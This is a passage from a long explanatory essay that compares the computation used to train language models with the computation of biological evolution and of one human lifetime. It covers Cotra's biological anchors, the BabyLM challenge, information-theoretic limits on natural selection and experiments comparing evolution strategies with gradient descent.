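The mixed ratio is still relevant to Allen's argument, which depends on how much computation engineers have to do themselves. Evolution's computation is already done, and engineers can use its results without repeating it, so only the computation they add matters to them. The ratio is much less useful for judging whether gradient descent is a better search method than natural selection, because the training started from things natural selection had already found.

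For that purpose, the inheritance should probably be measured by how much more computation engineers would need without it, rather than as 10^41 FLOP. If a network could reach the same abilities without human text using 10^30 FLOP, the text would save engineers about 10^30 FLOP, however much computation went into producing the people who wrote it. Nobody has trained a general-purpose model that way, so the saving is unknown, but there is a reasonable estimate for Go.

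### What self-play leaves out

DeepMind's two strongest Go programs of 2017 come close to a controlled experiment on learning without human games. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used the same kind of network and the same learning method, but Master began by imitating human games and received some hand-made descriptions of the board. Zero started from random play with only the rules, and it beat Master. Replacing the human games therefore took at most 3×10^23 FLOP, the compute used in Zero's entire training.

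People had put far more computation into Go than Zero's training used. If ten million players had each spent 1,000 hours on the game over the centuries, their brains would have performed about 4×10^28 FLOP, a hundred thousand times as much as Zero's training. The players were not trying to produce training data, so this comparison doesn't measure how well people learn, but it does show that the computation that went into human knowledge can far exceed the computation needed to replace it.

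AlphaGo Zero's designers still supplied the rules, a way to score finished games, a network suited to grid-shaped boards, the look-ahead search and gradient descent. If 20 people worked on it for three years, their brains performed about 2×10^24 FLOP, six times the program's training compute. Adding that hardly changes the 3×10^17-fold gap, but the designers' brains had evolved too, so the objection applies to them as it does to the people who wrote a training text.

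The argument has less force for game-playing programs that learn from their own games. The designers' code contains almost nothing about which moves are good, and the program learned its tens of millions of parameters through play. But the designers did provide a way of learning, whereas natural selection had to produce the rules by which synapses change with experience. MuZero went further by searching without the rules of the game, but DeepMind still designed its method of learning. Having an AI model such as Claude do the design work would not remove this inheritance from humans either, since Claude learned from human text.

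Go is also unusually easy to learn without people, because the rules determine who won. No amount of self-play would teach a network English, because the meanings of English words are human conventions. A network might still learn to reason or plan in a rich enough simulated world and then learn a human language from much less text, but nobody has shown this for general intelligence. Until somebody does, we can't tell whether human text reduces the computation needed by three orders of magnitude or by thirteen.

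## Comparing training with one human lifetime

Training GPT-6 Astra took about a thousand times more computation than a person's brain performs from birth to adulthood, but a hundred trillion times less than evolution took. Which comparison matters depends partly on whether training is more like one person's learning or like evolution, and researchers disagree about that.

### The lifetime anchor

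In Cotra's rival to the evolution anchor, training a transformative model takes about as much computation as a child's brain performs while growing up. She allows 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Counting only the first 20 years of life would lower the estimate only to 6×10^23 FLOP. The brain's assumed speed matters much more. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP for a lifetime, so GPT-6 Astra's training took between 10 and 100,000 times as much computation. A lifetime would take more than the training only if the brain's speed were above 10^18 FLOP/s. That is beyond Carlsmith's range, but some of the estimates that scale up from the retina reach 10^20, so it is probable but not certain that the training took more computation than a lifetime.

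| System | Training FLOP | Time a brain would take at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 1.8×10^19 | 5 hours |
| GPT-2 | 5×10^21 | 2 months |
| AlphaStar | 10^23 | 3 years |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6×10^24 | 80 years |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | 670 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | about 30,000 years |

GPT-6 Astra can also work in more subjects and languages than anyone could learn in one lifetime. Some of the extra computation presumably went toward that breadth, though nobody has measured how much.

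Cotra expected engineers to need more than the brain's 10^24 FLOP, so she raised her median for this hypothesis to 10^27, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that babies may be born with some understanding of faces, solid objects and the structure of language, which a network has to learn. Another was a brief survey by Christiano, who found that human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts.

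Even then she gave the lifetime anchor a probability of only about 5%. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have paid for it. She thought the hypothesis was most plausible if a model running at just 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s could learn from very short tasks, but she considered such a small model quite unlikely to be enough. Language models have since come close to these conditions. Llama 3.1 405B performs only about 4×10^12 FLOP/s when it processes text at a human reading pace of four words a second, and it learned mainly by predicting the next token. In hindsight 5% looks low, although no model has yet met her standard for transformative AI.

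### Words people meet and words models read

The difference in data is larger than the difference in computation. A person encounters roughly 200 million words by adulthood. A child who hears 7 million words a year, a high estimate, has heard 140 million by the age of 20, and reading for an hour a day for ten years adds about 50 million. Even someone who read four words a second, day and night, from birth to the age of 32 would read 4 billion words.

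Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 12 trillion words, or 60,000 times as many. The imaginary reader who never sleeps would need 3,000 lifetimes to read them. Cotra put GPT-3's training text at about 100 lifetimes of non-stop reading, so the gap has grown.

Yet Llama's training took only about 40 times as much computation as a human lifetime. It used about 3×10^12 FLOP for each word, while a brain performs about 3×10^15 for each word a person encounters by age 20. Much of the brain's work has nothing to do with words, so the difference per word is probably less than a thousandfold. The difference relative to experience is larger for AlphaStar, which by Cotra's count had 10,000 lifetimes of experience, though its training took a tenth of the computation of one lifetime.

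Counting words also leaves out most of what a child learns from, such as seeing and touching things and getting answers to questions. Including all this would narrow the gap, perhaps by a lot. But children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so sight can't be what lets humans learn from so few words.

### Training on a child's supply of text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition since 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from a human-sized amount of text. Alex Warstadt and the other organisers estimated that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by the age of 12, and rounded this up to 100 million. Entrants may train a model on that many words, or on 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a collection of text that includes a lot of transcribed speech and some children's books. They test the models on grammar and on understanding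 short texts. In a typical grammar question, the model gets two nearly identical sentences and has to give the grammatical one the higher probability.

In the first year, the winning entries used a network design called LTG-BERT and outscored models trained on trillions of words. Many other teams tried to imitate childhood by training on simple text before difficult text, but this mostly didn't help.

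Training on a small amount of text can still take a lot of computation, because a model can go over the same words many times. In 2024, entries with more training FLOP tended to score higher, and in 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes. The totals are still tiny. A network with 100 million parameters that makes ten passes over 100 million words uses about 8×10^17 FLOP, which is as much computation as a brain does in 13 minutes.

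Learning much of a language's grammar evidently doesn't require more words than a child hears. The trillions of additional words in a model's training data must mostly help with other things, such as factual knowledge and programming, and no BabyLM entry comes near GPT-6 Astra in those. The challenge therefore narrows the question of why models need so much more data than people but doesn't answer it, since people also learn to program from a few million words.

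Trained models learn quickly from the text in their prompts. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compares this with learning during training. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 can store only about 0.07 bits for each token of its training text. When it reads a prompt, it uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, 35 million times as much. Storage is only a rough guide to learning, but the difference suggests that a person picking up a new skill may be more like a model reading its prompt than a model in training.

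### Which process training resembles

A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of being born. Karpathy, a researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, uses this example to show how much evolution builds into an animal before it learns anything. A language model starts with random parameters. Karpathy calls pretraining on text "crappy evolution" because it brings the model to a point where it can learn by trial and error. He thinks engineers are imitating documents that people wrote rather than rerunning natural selection, and he expects the result to be a different kind of intelligence from an animal's.

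In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placed pretraining and reinforcement learning between human evolution and human learning, and a model's learning from its prompt between long-term and short-term human learning. His main evidence was that models start almost blank and need trillions of tokens, more than any human sees. Patel was not fully persuaded, and asked why companies build special environments to teach a model particular office programs if a trained model can learn as it works. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to make models generalise, as broad training text did for earlier models, and not to cover every skill.

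Patel had raised the more basic objection to Karpathy that evolution supplies a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. The size of the genome supports this objection. Cotra puts it at 750 megabytes, which is more compact than Patel's figure of three gigabytes because his allows a whole byte for each letter of DNA. Her figure is about 6×10^9 bits, and the brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so the genome has less than one bit for every 10,000 synapses. It cannot specify each connection separately, so it has to contain something more like rules for growing a brain and for learning. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome.

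Karpathy agreed that the genome must encode learning algorithms, but replied that pretraining teaches a network both facts and general methods of solving problems, including the ability to learn from a prompt. He suspects that the facts get in the way and would like to remove most of them. If he is right, only part of pretraining corresponds to anything evolution did.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* simulates both evolution and learning, which gives some idea of what evolution might contribute. Selection acts on a network's starting parameters, and each network's score depends on how well it performs after a period of learning. One of the paper's reviewers said the evolved networks show signs of having learned how to learn, though they do not learn the task itself through selection. Another objected that a realistic test would evolve networks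 on many tasks and then measure how fast they learn a particular one.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues against the evolutionary analogy because animals take billions of learning steps during their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die. Selection then slightly changes the mix of traits in the next generation, which has to start learning again. A training run keeps its progress from one step to the next, as a brain does during life. This contrast is slightly overstated, because parents teach their young and beavers leave dams behind, but very little of what an animal learns reaches its genes.

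Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, also prefers the lifetime analogy. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to the code that programmers write, learning during life to running that code, and the adult mind to the trained model. In his analogy, nothing the computer does corresponds to evolution, because engineers, rather than an evolutionary search, design the learning algorithm. He points out that people built flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by breeding aircraft.

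But Byrnes was writing mainly about future human-level AI, and he did not claim that existing language models learn as people do. A person who notices that two facts seem to conflict can work out how to reconcile them and build on the answer later. GPT-3 cannot do this in the same way because its parameters stay fixed after training. Byrnes expects human-level AI to keep learning as it works.

| | Evolution | One human lifetime | Training a language model |
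|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The first nervous systems | A newborn's brain | Random parameters in a designed network |
| What changes | Genomes | Mainly synapses | Parameters |
| Source of the learning method | Natural selection | The genome | Engineers |
| What each step keeps | Inherited traits, but little of what animals learned | Much of what the person has learned | Most of what the network has learned |
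| Computation | 10^41 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Up to about 10^27 FLOP |

Training works much like learning within a lifetime, but its blank start and need for large amounts of data are more like evolution. The amount of computation also lies between the two, though much closer to a lifetime. Cotra put 75% of her probability on other hypotheses, with medians between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, so her forecast did not depend on choosing either comparison. Most of these other hypotheses assumed a network that takes somewhat more computation to run than a brain and learns about as efficiently as the networks of 2020.

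### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that neither biological figure is useful for predicting how much computation AI will require, because that amount depends on how much its builders know and falls as they learn more. He considers evolution's total to be one data point about a process that works very differently. He recalls that Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

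Yudkowsky compares the argument to one about energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know roughly how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how each uses computation, and Yudkowsky thinks the argument about computation seems reasonable only because of this ignorance.

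GPT-6 Astra illustrates his point. A brain uses 2×10^10 joules in 10^9 seconds. At the 5×10^11 FLOP per joule of a large cluster of H100 chips, training the model would take 2×10^15 joules, which is 100,000 times as much. Training would therefore use as much computation as a thousand human lifetimes and as much energy as a hundred thousand, and neither number is the single correct ratio.

Yudkowsky does accept the brain's computation as an upper limit for a sufficiently skilled designer. He is confident that a mind at least as capable as a human's could run on less computation than the brain puts to use. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel much that a fast chip could do in sequence with less computation. Cotra similarly treated evolution's total as a likely ceiling, giving a 90% probability that this amount or less would be enough. Yudkowsky's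 objection applies much more strongly to treating a biological figure as the most likely requirement than to treating it as a ceiling.

Events have not settled the dispute. Astral Codex Ten credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than Cotra did. But it notes that the new paradigm he thought might bring it had not appeared by early 2026, and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends in computation. The success of those trends is little evidence for the lifetime or evolution anchors, because the two lie at opposite ends of Cotra's range and their effects on her forecast largely cancel out. Removing both would barely change it.

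### The question behind each comparison

The lifetime comparison helps us judge how well a learning method uses experience. On current figures, language models need tens of thousands of times more words than people, and probably more computation, at least to reach their present breadth. But evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so comparing a newborn with a randomly initialised network also compares evolution's preparation with the engineers' design, not just the two learning methods. A fairer test would give the network a newborn's built-in tendencies, but nobody knows how to specify them.

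Evolution's total of 10^41 FLOP is relevant to how much computation it took to evolve a brain that can learn so well, starting without one. The total includes the learning that animals did during their lives, because their nervous systems kept working whether or not selection was changing the species. The computation in one human lifetime is therefore a small part of evolution's total, as well as an alternative figure to compare with training compute.

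## Theory of how much each trial teaches selection and gradient descent

A *C. elegans* worm's nervous system performs about 3×10^9 FLOP per generation, but almost none of that work reaches the worm's genes. Whether the worm starved, escaped a predator or found food by an unusual route, selection depends only on how many offspring it leaves. One worm can lay about 300 eggs, so recording the number takes roughly 8 bits. That number reflects the combined effects of all the worm's genes and a large amount of luck.

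A gradient has a separate number for each parameter. Information theory gives a way to estimate how much of an advantage this gives gradient descent over selection, and how much sexual reproduction narrows the gap.

### One bit per generation without sex

Suppose every animal in an asexual population has two offspring, and only the fitter half of the offspring survive to breed. The population stays the same size, and a line of descent can at most double its share each generation, which happens when all its offspring survive. A mutation carried by one animal in 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to spread to the whole population.

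Without selection, that animal's descendants would still take over one time in 1,024, or 2^10, by chance. Selection has turned an accident with a probability of 2^−10 into a certainty, which amounts to ten bits in ten generations. In general:

bits per generation ≤ log2(1 ÷ share of offspring that survive to breed)

If half of the offspring survive, selection can add at most one bit of information per generation. If one in a thousand survives, as in many fish, the limit is about ten bits, but the real gain is much smaller because most young fish die for reasons that have little to do with their genes. At one generation a year and one bit per generation, selection would supply 6×10^8 bits over 600 million years, a tenth of what the human genome could hold.

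### How recombination raises the rate

The one-bit limit holds because an asexual animal inherits everything from a single line of ancestors. A sexual animal has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, and selection has acted on all of them. In the chapter "Why have sex?" of his 2003 textbook on information theory, the physicist David MacKay calculated how much information this could add.

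His model genome has G genes, each with a good and a bad version, and an animal's fitness is simply the number of good ones. If half of the versions in a well-mixed population are good, the animals have G/2 good genes on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Breeding only from the better half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations:

0.8 × √G/2 = 0.4√G

With 10^8 genes, that is 4,000 more good genes in one generation. Mating then shuffles the survivors' genes, which restores much of the spread, so the next generation can make a similar gain. MacKay counts each good gene as one bit, so the population gains on the order of √G bits per generation. It would have nearly all the good versions after roughly 10,000 generations, whereas an asexual population would need tens of millions.

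The model assumes that genes mix independently, that the fittest half always survives and that the population is large. Its most doubtful assumption is that each gene's contribution to fitness doesn't depend on the other genes. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe the opposite extreme, where the effect of every DNA letter depends on all the others. A population that starts from one random genome of 5 million letters then stops improving after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change would make it worse. With no interactions, it would keep improving until every letter was the best one, which would take changes to about three-quarters of them. Real genomes lie between these extremes, since interactions are common but rarely involve everything at once. MacKay's rate is therefore closer to a best case than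 to an average.

Even so, sex clearly affects how much information selection can support. The blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* used the one-bit limit to argue that the meaningful part of human DNA must fit into 25 megabytes. An addendum reports that a simple simulation of a sexual population did not match this bound. When Wei Dai rewrote the program, the amount of information that selection could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple it. If that held generally, the whole human genome could be meaningful.

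### A limit that covers both cases

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They compare the probability of each evolutionary outcome with selection, p, and without it, q, and add up the following over all the outcomes:

information = sum of p × log2(p ÷ q)

Take a gene with two versions that are equally likely without selection. Selection that guarantees the good version stores one bit, and selection that raises its chance to only 60% stores 0.03 bits. The bound on the gain is:

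bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection picks both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally animals reproduce. It is 0 if all of them can expect the same number of offspring, and 1 if half of them breed equally and the rest don't breed. When C is 1, the limit is one or two bits per animal, whereas the older limit was one bit for the whole population. That much tighter limit still applies to an asexual population that keeps half its offspring.

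Populations come close to the ceiling only where selection on each gene is weak. Suppose one animal in 100 carries a useful mutation and is the only one to breed. The mutation takes over at once, so the genome gains log2(100) = 6.6 bits from 6.6 units of selection, or one bit per unit. Much of that selection went into making the mutation spread quickly, which leaves no trace in the genome. Weak selection slightly changes a mutation's odds of taking over but hardly changes how fast it spreads, so it yields up to 100 bits per unit of selection in a population of 100. Because each gene gains very little, this requires a great many genes.

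Hledík and colleagues show what the bound would allow for a species with an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of only 0.03:

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

A million generations could then fill a tenth of the human genome. They doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions can reverse earlier progress.

Mutation also keeps damaging what selection has built up, so part of the cost goes into maintenance. For strong selection, the information that a population can maintain per unit of cost is about 0.69/μ bits, where μ is the mutation rate. For weak selection it is up to:

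N ÷ [μ × (1 + 4Nμ)]

In one simulation, a population of 40 animals with 1,000 two-version genes and free recombination maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 per generation. That is 71,000 bits per unit of cost, close to the formula's 74,000 and about 50 times the figure for strong selection. Each gene stored only 0.088 bits, equivalent to having the good version about 67% of the time. But across all 1,000 genes, the animals had roughly 670 good versions instead of 500, which would almost never happen by chance.

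Nobody has found a general limit for maintaining information, and Hledík and colleagues make no claim about how much information any real genome contains. The theory therefore allows a very wide range for the computation needed per bit. A million worms perform 3×10^15 FLOP per generation, so each bit takes 3×10^15 FLOP at a rate of one bit per generation, but only 3×10^9 FLOP at one bit per worm.

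### Why slopes are cheap

Gradient-based search assigns credit by calculating how a small change in each adjustable input would affect a program's score. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) describes a single run of the program as yielding one number, its score. A backward pass yields one number for each adjustable input and takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for that run. This is called the cheap-gradient principle.

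The multiple depends on what one counts. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a theorem by Baur and Strassen that the most efficient way to calculate all the slopes of a polynomial takes at most five times as many steps as the most efficient way to calculate the polynomial itself. For programs in general, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the multiple below six and typically at two or three. Training a language model is usually said to take three times the arithmetic of running it, which falls in that range.

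Finite differences, which nudges one parameter at a time, needs one run for each parameter and one more for comparison. A network with 10^11 parameters takes about 2×10^11 FLOP to process one token, so the two methods compare as follows:

| Method | Runs or equivalent | FLOP for one token | FLOP for one step on a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 1 | 2×10^11 | 2×10^17 |
| All slopes by backpropagation | 3 | 6×10^11 | 6×10^17 |
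| All slopes by finite differences | 10^11 + 1 | 2×10^22 | 2×10^28 |

A single training step by finite differences would take about 20 times as much computation as GPT-6 Astra's entire training. Backpropagation reduces the computation for a step by a factor of 3×10^10. Its main drawback is that it uses more memory, because the computer has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass reaches them.

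Calculating second derivatives, which describe how each slope changes as each parameter changes, takes much more work than calculating slopes. A network with n parameters has n² second derivatives, and calculating all of them takes on the order of n times as much work as one run. A network with 10^11 parameters has 10^22 of them, far more than any computer could store.

Backpropagation also needs a record of the calculations that produced a score to trace back through. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that a score from a physical measurement has no such record and is usually inexact as well. Natural selection is in this position, since no mechanism traces a death back through the weather, the soil and other animals to a letter of DNA.

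### The penalty for having many parameters

A gradient-free search can change all the parameters at once in a random direction, rather than testing each one separately. It measures how much the score changes and moves along that direction by an amount that depends on the result. Each step takes only two runs, however large the network is.

The catch is that a random direction is almost useless when there are many parameters. With two parameters, it often points roughly up or down the slope. With d parameters it is nearly at right angles to the gradient, and on average captures only 1/d of the gradient's squared length. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, worked out the consequence for convex problems, whose error surface is shaped like a bowl. After k steps, the bounds on the remaining error shrink in proportion to:

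- 1/√k for a method that uses the gradient
- √d/√k for a method that uses two scores per step

The gradient-free method thus needs about d times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Duchi and colleagues also proved that no method using pairs of scores can do much better in the worst case. For 10^11 parameters, this penalty is about as large as that of finite differences, which take 10^11 runs to find the right direction once. Testing a random direction takes only two runs but makes about a 10^11th of the progress. A large population can test many directions at the same time, which reduces the number of generations but not the total computation.

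The result also assumes that both runs use the same sample of data, so luck affects them equally and largely cancels out. Siblings in the wild meet different predators and find different food. Natural selection has to average out the noise from these differences over many lives, which makes the penalty even larger.

However, networks do not have bowl-shaped error surfaces, and the worst case assumes that every direction matters. If the error hardly changes in most directions, a random step can move along them without doing harm, and only the directions that matter slow the search. Researchers measure the number of such directions by the effective rank, which is the sum of the surface's curvatures divided by the largest. For curvatures of 4, 2 and 2 and a billion zeros, the effective rank is 2.

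*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) showed that under suitable conditions the speed of a gradient-free search depends on the effective rank instead of the number of parameters, and used such a search to adapt models with up to 66 billion parameters to new tasks. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) cites many studies in which nearly all the curvatures were close to zero and only a handful were large. According to *On the Convergence of Zeroth-Order Federated Tuning for Large Language Models* (2024), adapting a model can involve as few as 200 dimensions. A penalty of 200 would be nearly nine orders of magnitude smaller than a penalty of 10^11.

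But gradient descent had already trained all of these models. Malladi and colleagues' method worked only when they phrased the new task like the text the model had learned from, so the model needed to change little. There is no comparable theory for a network that starts with random parameters, and such a network probably has far more to learn than 200 dimensions can describe.

Evolution may benefit from a similar reduction. Selection acts on genomes rather than individual synapses, so it searches over at most 3×10^9 DNA letters instead of 10^14 connections. Peck and Waxman estimate that small changes typically reduce fitness in at least 7% of the human genome, or about 2×10^8 letters. If the rules for growing a brain make some useful changes easy to reach, the number of directions that matter could be much lower still, though nobody has measured it.

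### One score for a long attempt

Reinforcement learning is more like evolution than pretraining is, because it gives a language model much less feedback per token. During pretraining, the training program calculates an error for every token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, a model may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens before receiving a single score, often just pass or fail.

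If the model succeeds with probability p, the result of an attempt contains on average:

−p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p) bits

Learning whether an attempt succeeded gives, on average, one bit of information if the model succeeds half the time, and 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, gives a rule of thumb of about one bit per attempt.

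*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage for each token of its training text. This assumes about 30 bits per parameter, roughly what a parameter takes up in computer memory. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found that models can store only about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would reduce GPT-4's figure to about 0.4 bits per token. Pretraining on 100,000 tokens could then store up to 40,000 bits, while a reinforcement learning attempt of the same length supplies at most one bit.

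Unlike natural selection, reinforcement learning still uses backpropagation, which finds how every parameter affects the probability of the tokens the model produced. But the score determines only whether to make the whole attempt more or less likely, so a good answer also reinforces the useless steps along the way. Averaging over many attempts gradually separates the useful steps from the useless ones. Some systems learn more from each attempt, as AlphaGo Zero did with its look-ahead search.

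The small amount of information may be enough because the model has little left to learn. *sft v rl* (2025) relays a calculation by John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines. A set of 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits. Schulman argues that this is why engineers can keep a model's parameters fixed and train a small add-on instead, with results as good as training the whole model. Even the smallest such add-on for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store 320,000 bits. A language model that started from random parameters would learn little from the same number of bits.

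### The cost of a stored bit

Dividing each total by the information that the process left behind gives a cost per bit. The human genome can hold at most 6×10^9 bits, or two for each of its 3×10^9 letters:

10^41 FLOP ÷ 6×10^9 bits = 1.7×10^31 FLOP per bit

Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train and can store 1.5×10^12 bits at 3.6 bits per parameter:

3.8×10^25 FLOP ÷ 1.5×10^12 bits = 2.6×10^13 FLOP per bit

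On these figures, evolution used about 6×10^17 times as much computation per bit as Meta did. Its total computation was only 2.6×10^15 times as large. The rest of the difference comes from the model's capacity, which is about 240 times that of the genome.

The storage figure is uncertain. Morris and colleagues measured it by training models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and finding the most they could memorise. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the result to Llama assumes that it holds for a model 270 times larger. With a different set-up, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would lower the ratio to about 10^17. Counting only the 7% of the genome that is clearly under selection would raise the ratio more than tenfold.

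A larger problem is that the two kinds of bit measure different things. The 3.6 bits are a capacity for memorising random data, which is a poor measure of how useful the contents are. The genome's 6×10^9 bits are also a capacity, and chance has determined much of the sequence. Counting only the letters under selection can still give too high a figure. In the extreme case Peck and Waxman describe, all 5 million letters are under selection at the end, so the count gives 10 million bits, although selection changed only about 17 letters. Leaving out letters with no detectable selection could also make the count too low, because Hledík and colleagues show that many weakly selected genes can together hold a lot of information.

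The calculation also divides the compute of all animal evolution by the information in the human genome alone. Most of the 10^41 FLOP took place in animals that were not human ancestors, and selection left information in their species' genomes too. If a million species each held as many unique bits, the estimate would fall to about 10^25 FLOP per bit. Related species share much of their DNA, so the real reduction would be smaller. Part of the human genome, including the instructions for basic cell chemistry, is also older than neurons, so no nervous system contributed to it.

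Bits also differ in what they do. One of the genome's rules for growing a brain may affect billions of synapses, while many of a language model's bits record single facts, such as the date of a battle.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard they were to find. Finding a random 40-bit password by trial and error can take up to about 10^12 guesses, but copying it takes only a moment if someone has written it down. Llama learned largely from text in which people had already written down what they knew, and natural selection had no such source.

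## Experiments that train networks with and without gradients

In the worst case, the number of steps a gradient-free search needs, relative to a gradient-based one, grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the network. The difference could be far smaller if only a few directions in parameter space matter. Researchers have measured the difference by training the same or a similar network on the same task with both methods. Gradient-free search has sometimes needed less computation than the gradient-based method, and at most about 100,000 times as much.

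### How an evolution strategy works

Most of the experiments use an evolution strategy, a type of algorithm that dates from the 1970s. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied a simple version to neural networks. It repeats four steps:

1. Perturb: make many copies of the network and add small random noise to every parameter of each copy.
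2. Score: run each copy on the task and record a single number.
3. Average: multiply each copy's noise by its score, then average over all the copies.
4. Update: move the original network a small step in the direction of that average, discard the copies and start again.

As a formula, with "noise size" meaning the standard deviation of the noise:

new value = old value + step size × average of (score × noise) ÷ (noise size)²

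Noise that came with a high score counts for more, so the average favours changes that helped. The toy network with parameters 3 and 0.5 shows how this recovers the gradient. Its error is 4, and backpropagation gives slopes of −4 and −24. Adding 0.1 to both parameters lowers the error to 1.64, and subtracting 0.1 from both raises it to 7.18. Raising only the first and lowering the second gives 6.35, and the opposite change gives 2.31. Weighting the four changes by their errors and averaging them gives slopes of −3.76 and −23.96, close to the slopes from backpropagation. But it took four runs to find two slopes. With millions of parameters and only thousands of copies, the average is mostly random error.

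The averaging step merges thousands of offspring into one parent, and natural selection does nothing like that. A genetic algorithm is closer to nature because it keeps the best networks, makes randomly changed copies of them, and discards the rest.

### Games and simulated walking

Salimans and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train networks to play 51 Atari games and compared the scores with those of A3C, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. The evolution strategy scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. It trained on a billion frames of each game, about three times as many as A3C, but needed only about a third of the computation per frame because it skipped backpropagation, so the two methods used about the same computation in total.

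On six simulated robot tasks, with small networks of two 64-unit layers, the evolution strategy needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much practice as a gradient-based method called TRPO to reach the same level. The evolution strategy was much easier to spread over many processors because they only have to exchange scores. With it, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on 18 cores. The total work was similar, at about 240 and 200 core-hours.

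*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a genetic algorithm on 13 Atari games, using a network with over four million parameters and a population of 1,000. Each generation, the algorithm picked parents at random from the top scorers, copied them with added noise and kept the best network unchanged. Each offspring had one parent, as in an asexual species. The algorithm outscored each of two gradient-based methods, A3C and DQN, on six of the 13 games. It used a quarter of A3C's computation and a fifth of DQN's. On humanoid walking it did much worse, taking about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy to reach a slightly lower standard.

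The Atari result is less impressive than it looks, because some of the games required little search. Such and colleagues also generated networks at random, with no selection between generations, and kept the best. These networks beat DQN on three games and A3C on six. In *Frostbite*, one random network scored 3,620, while DQN averaged 797 after seven to ten days of training. Such and colleagues also used the original DQN rather than its improved successors, so they were comparing against fairly weak gradient-based methods.

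Backpropagation also can't trace a final score back through the game in these tasks, so gradient-based methods such as A3C and TRPO have to estimate the gradient by trying actions and reinforcing those that preceded high scores. Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in this estimate grows with the number of actions in an attempt, unless the method uses techniques that can bias the estimate. An evolution strategy avoids this growth in noise because each copy of the network keeps the same parameters throughout an attempt.

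### How closely the estimate follows the true gradient

Recognising handwritten digits gives a cleaner test, because backpropagation can calculate the exact gradient. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) trained a network with 3.3 million parameters on batches of 50 images. With 10,000 copies of the network per update, the evolution strategy's estimate had a 3.9% correlation with the exact gradient. After 2,000 updates the network classified 96.99% of the test images correctly, while gradient descent reached 98.69%.

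A gradient descent update takes about as much computation as three runs of the network. The evolution strategy used 10,000 runs, or about 3,300 times as much computation, and still made more than twice as many mistakes.

To find out what it would take to draw level, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with true gradients to which they had added random noise. This imitated the evolution strategy almost perfectly and ran much faster. A correlation of 20% was enough to reach 98.99% after 40,000 updates, against 99.11% for gradient descent. Getting that correlation from an evolution strategy took about 274,000 copies per update:

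274,000 runs ÷ 3 runs ≈ 91,000

The penalty for matching gradient descent is thus about five orders of magnitude, though Zhang and colleagues predicted this figure and did not train a network with that many copies. Many copies are needed because the correlation grows only with the square root of their number, so raising it fivefold takes about 25 times as many.

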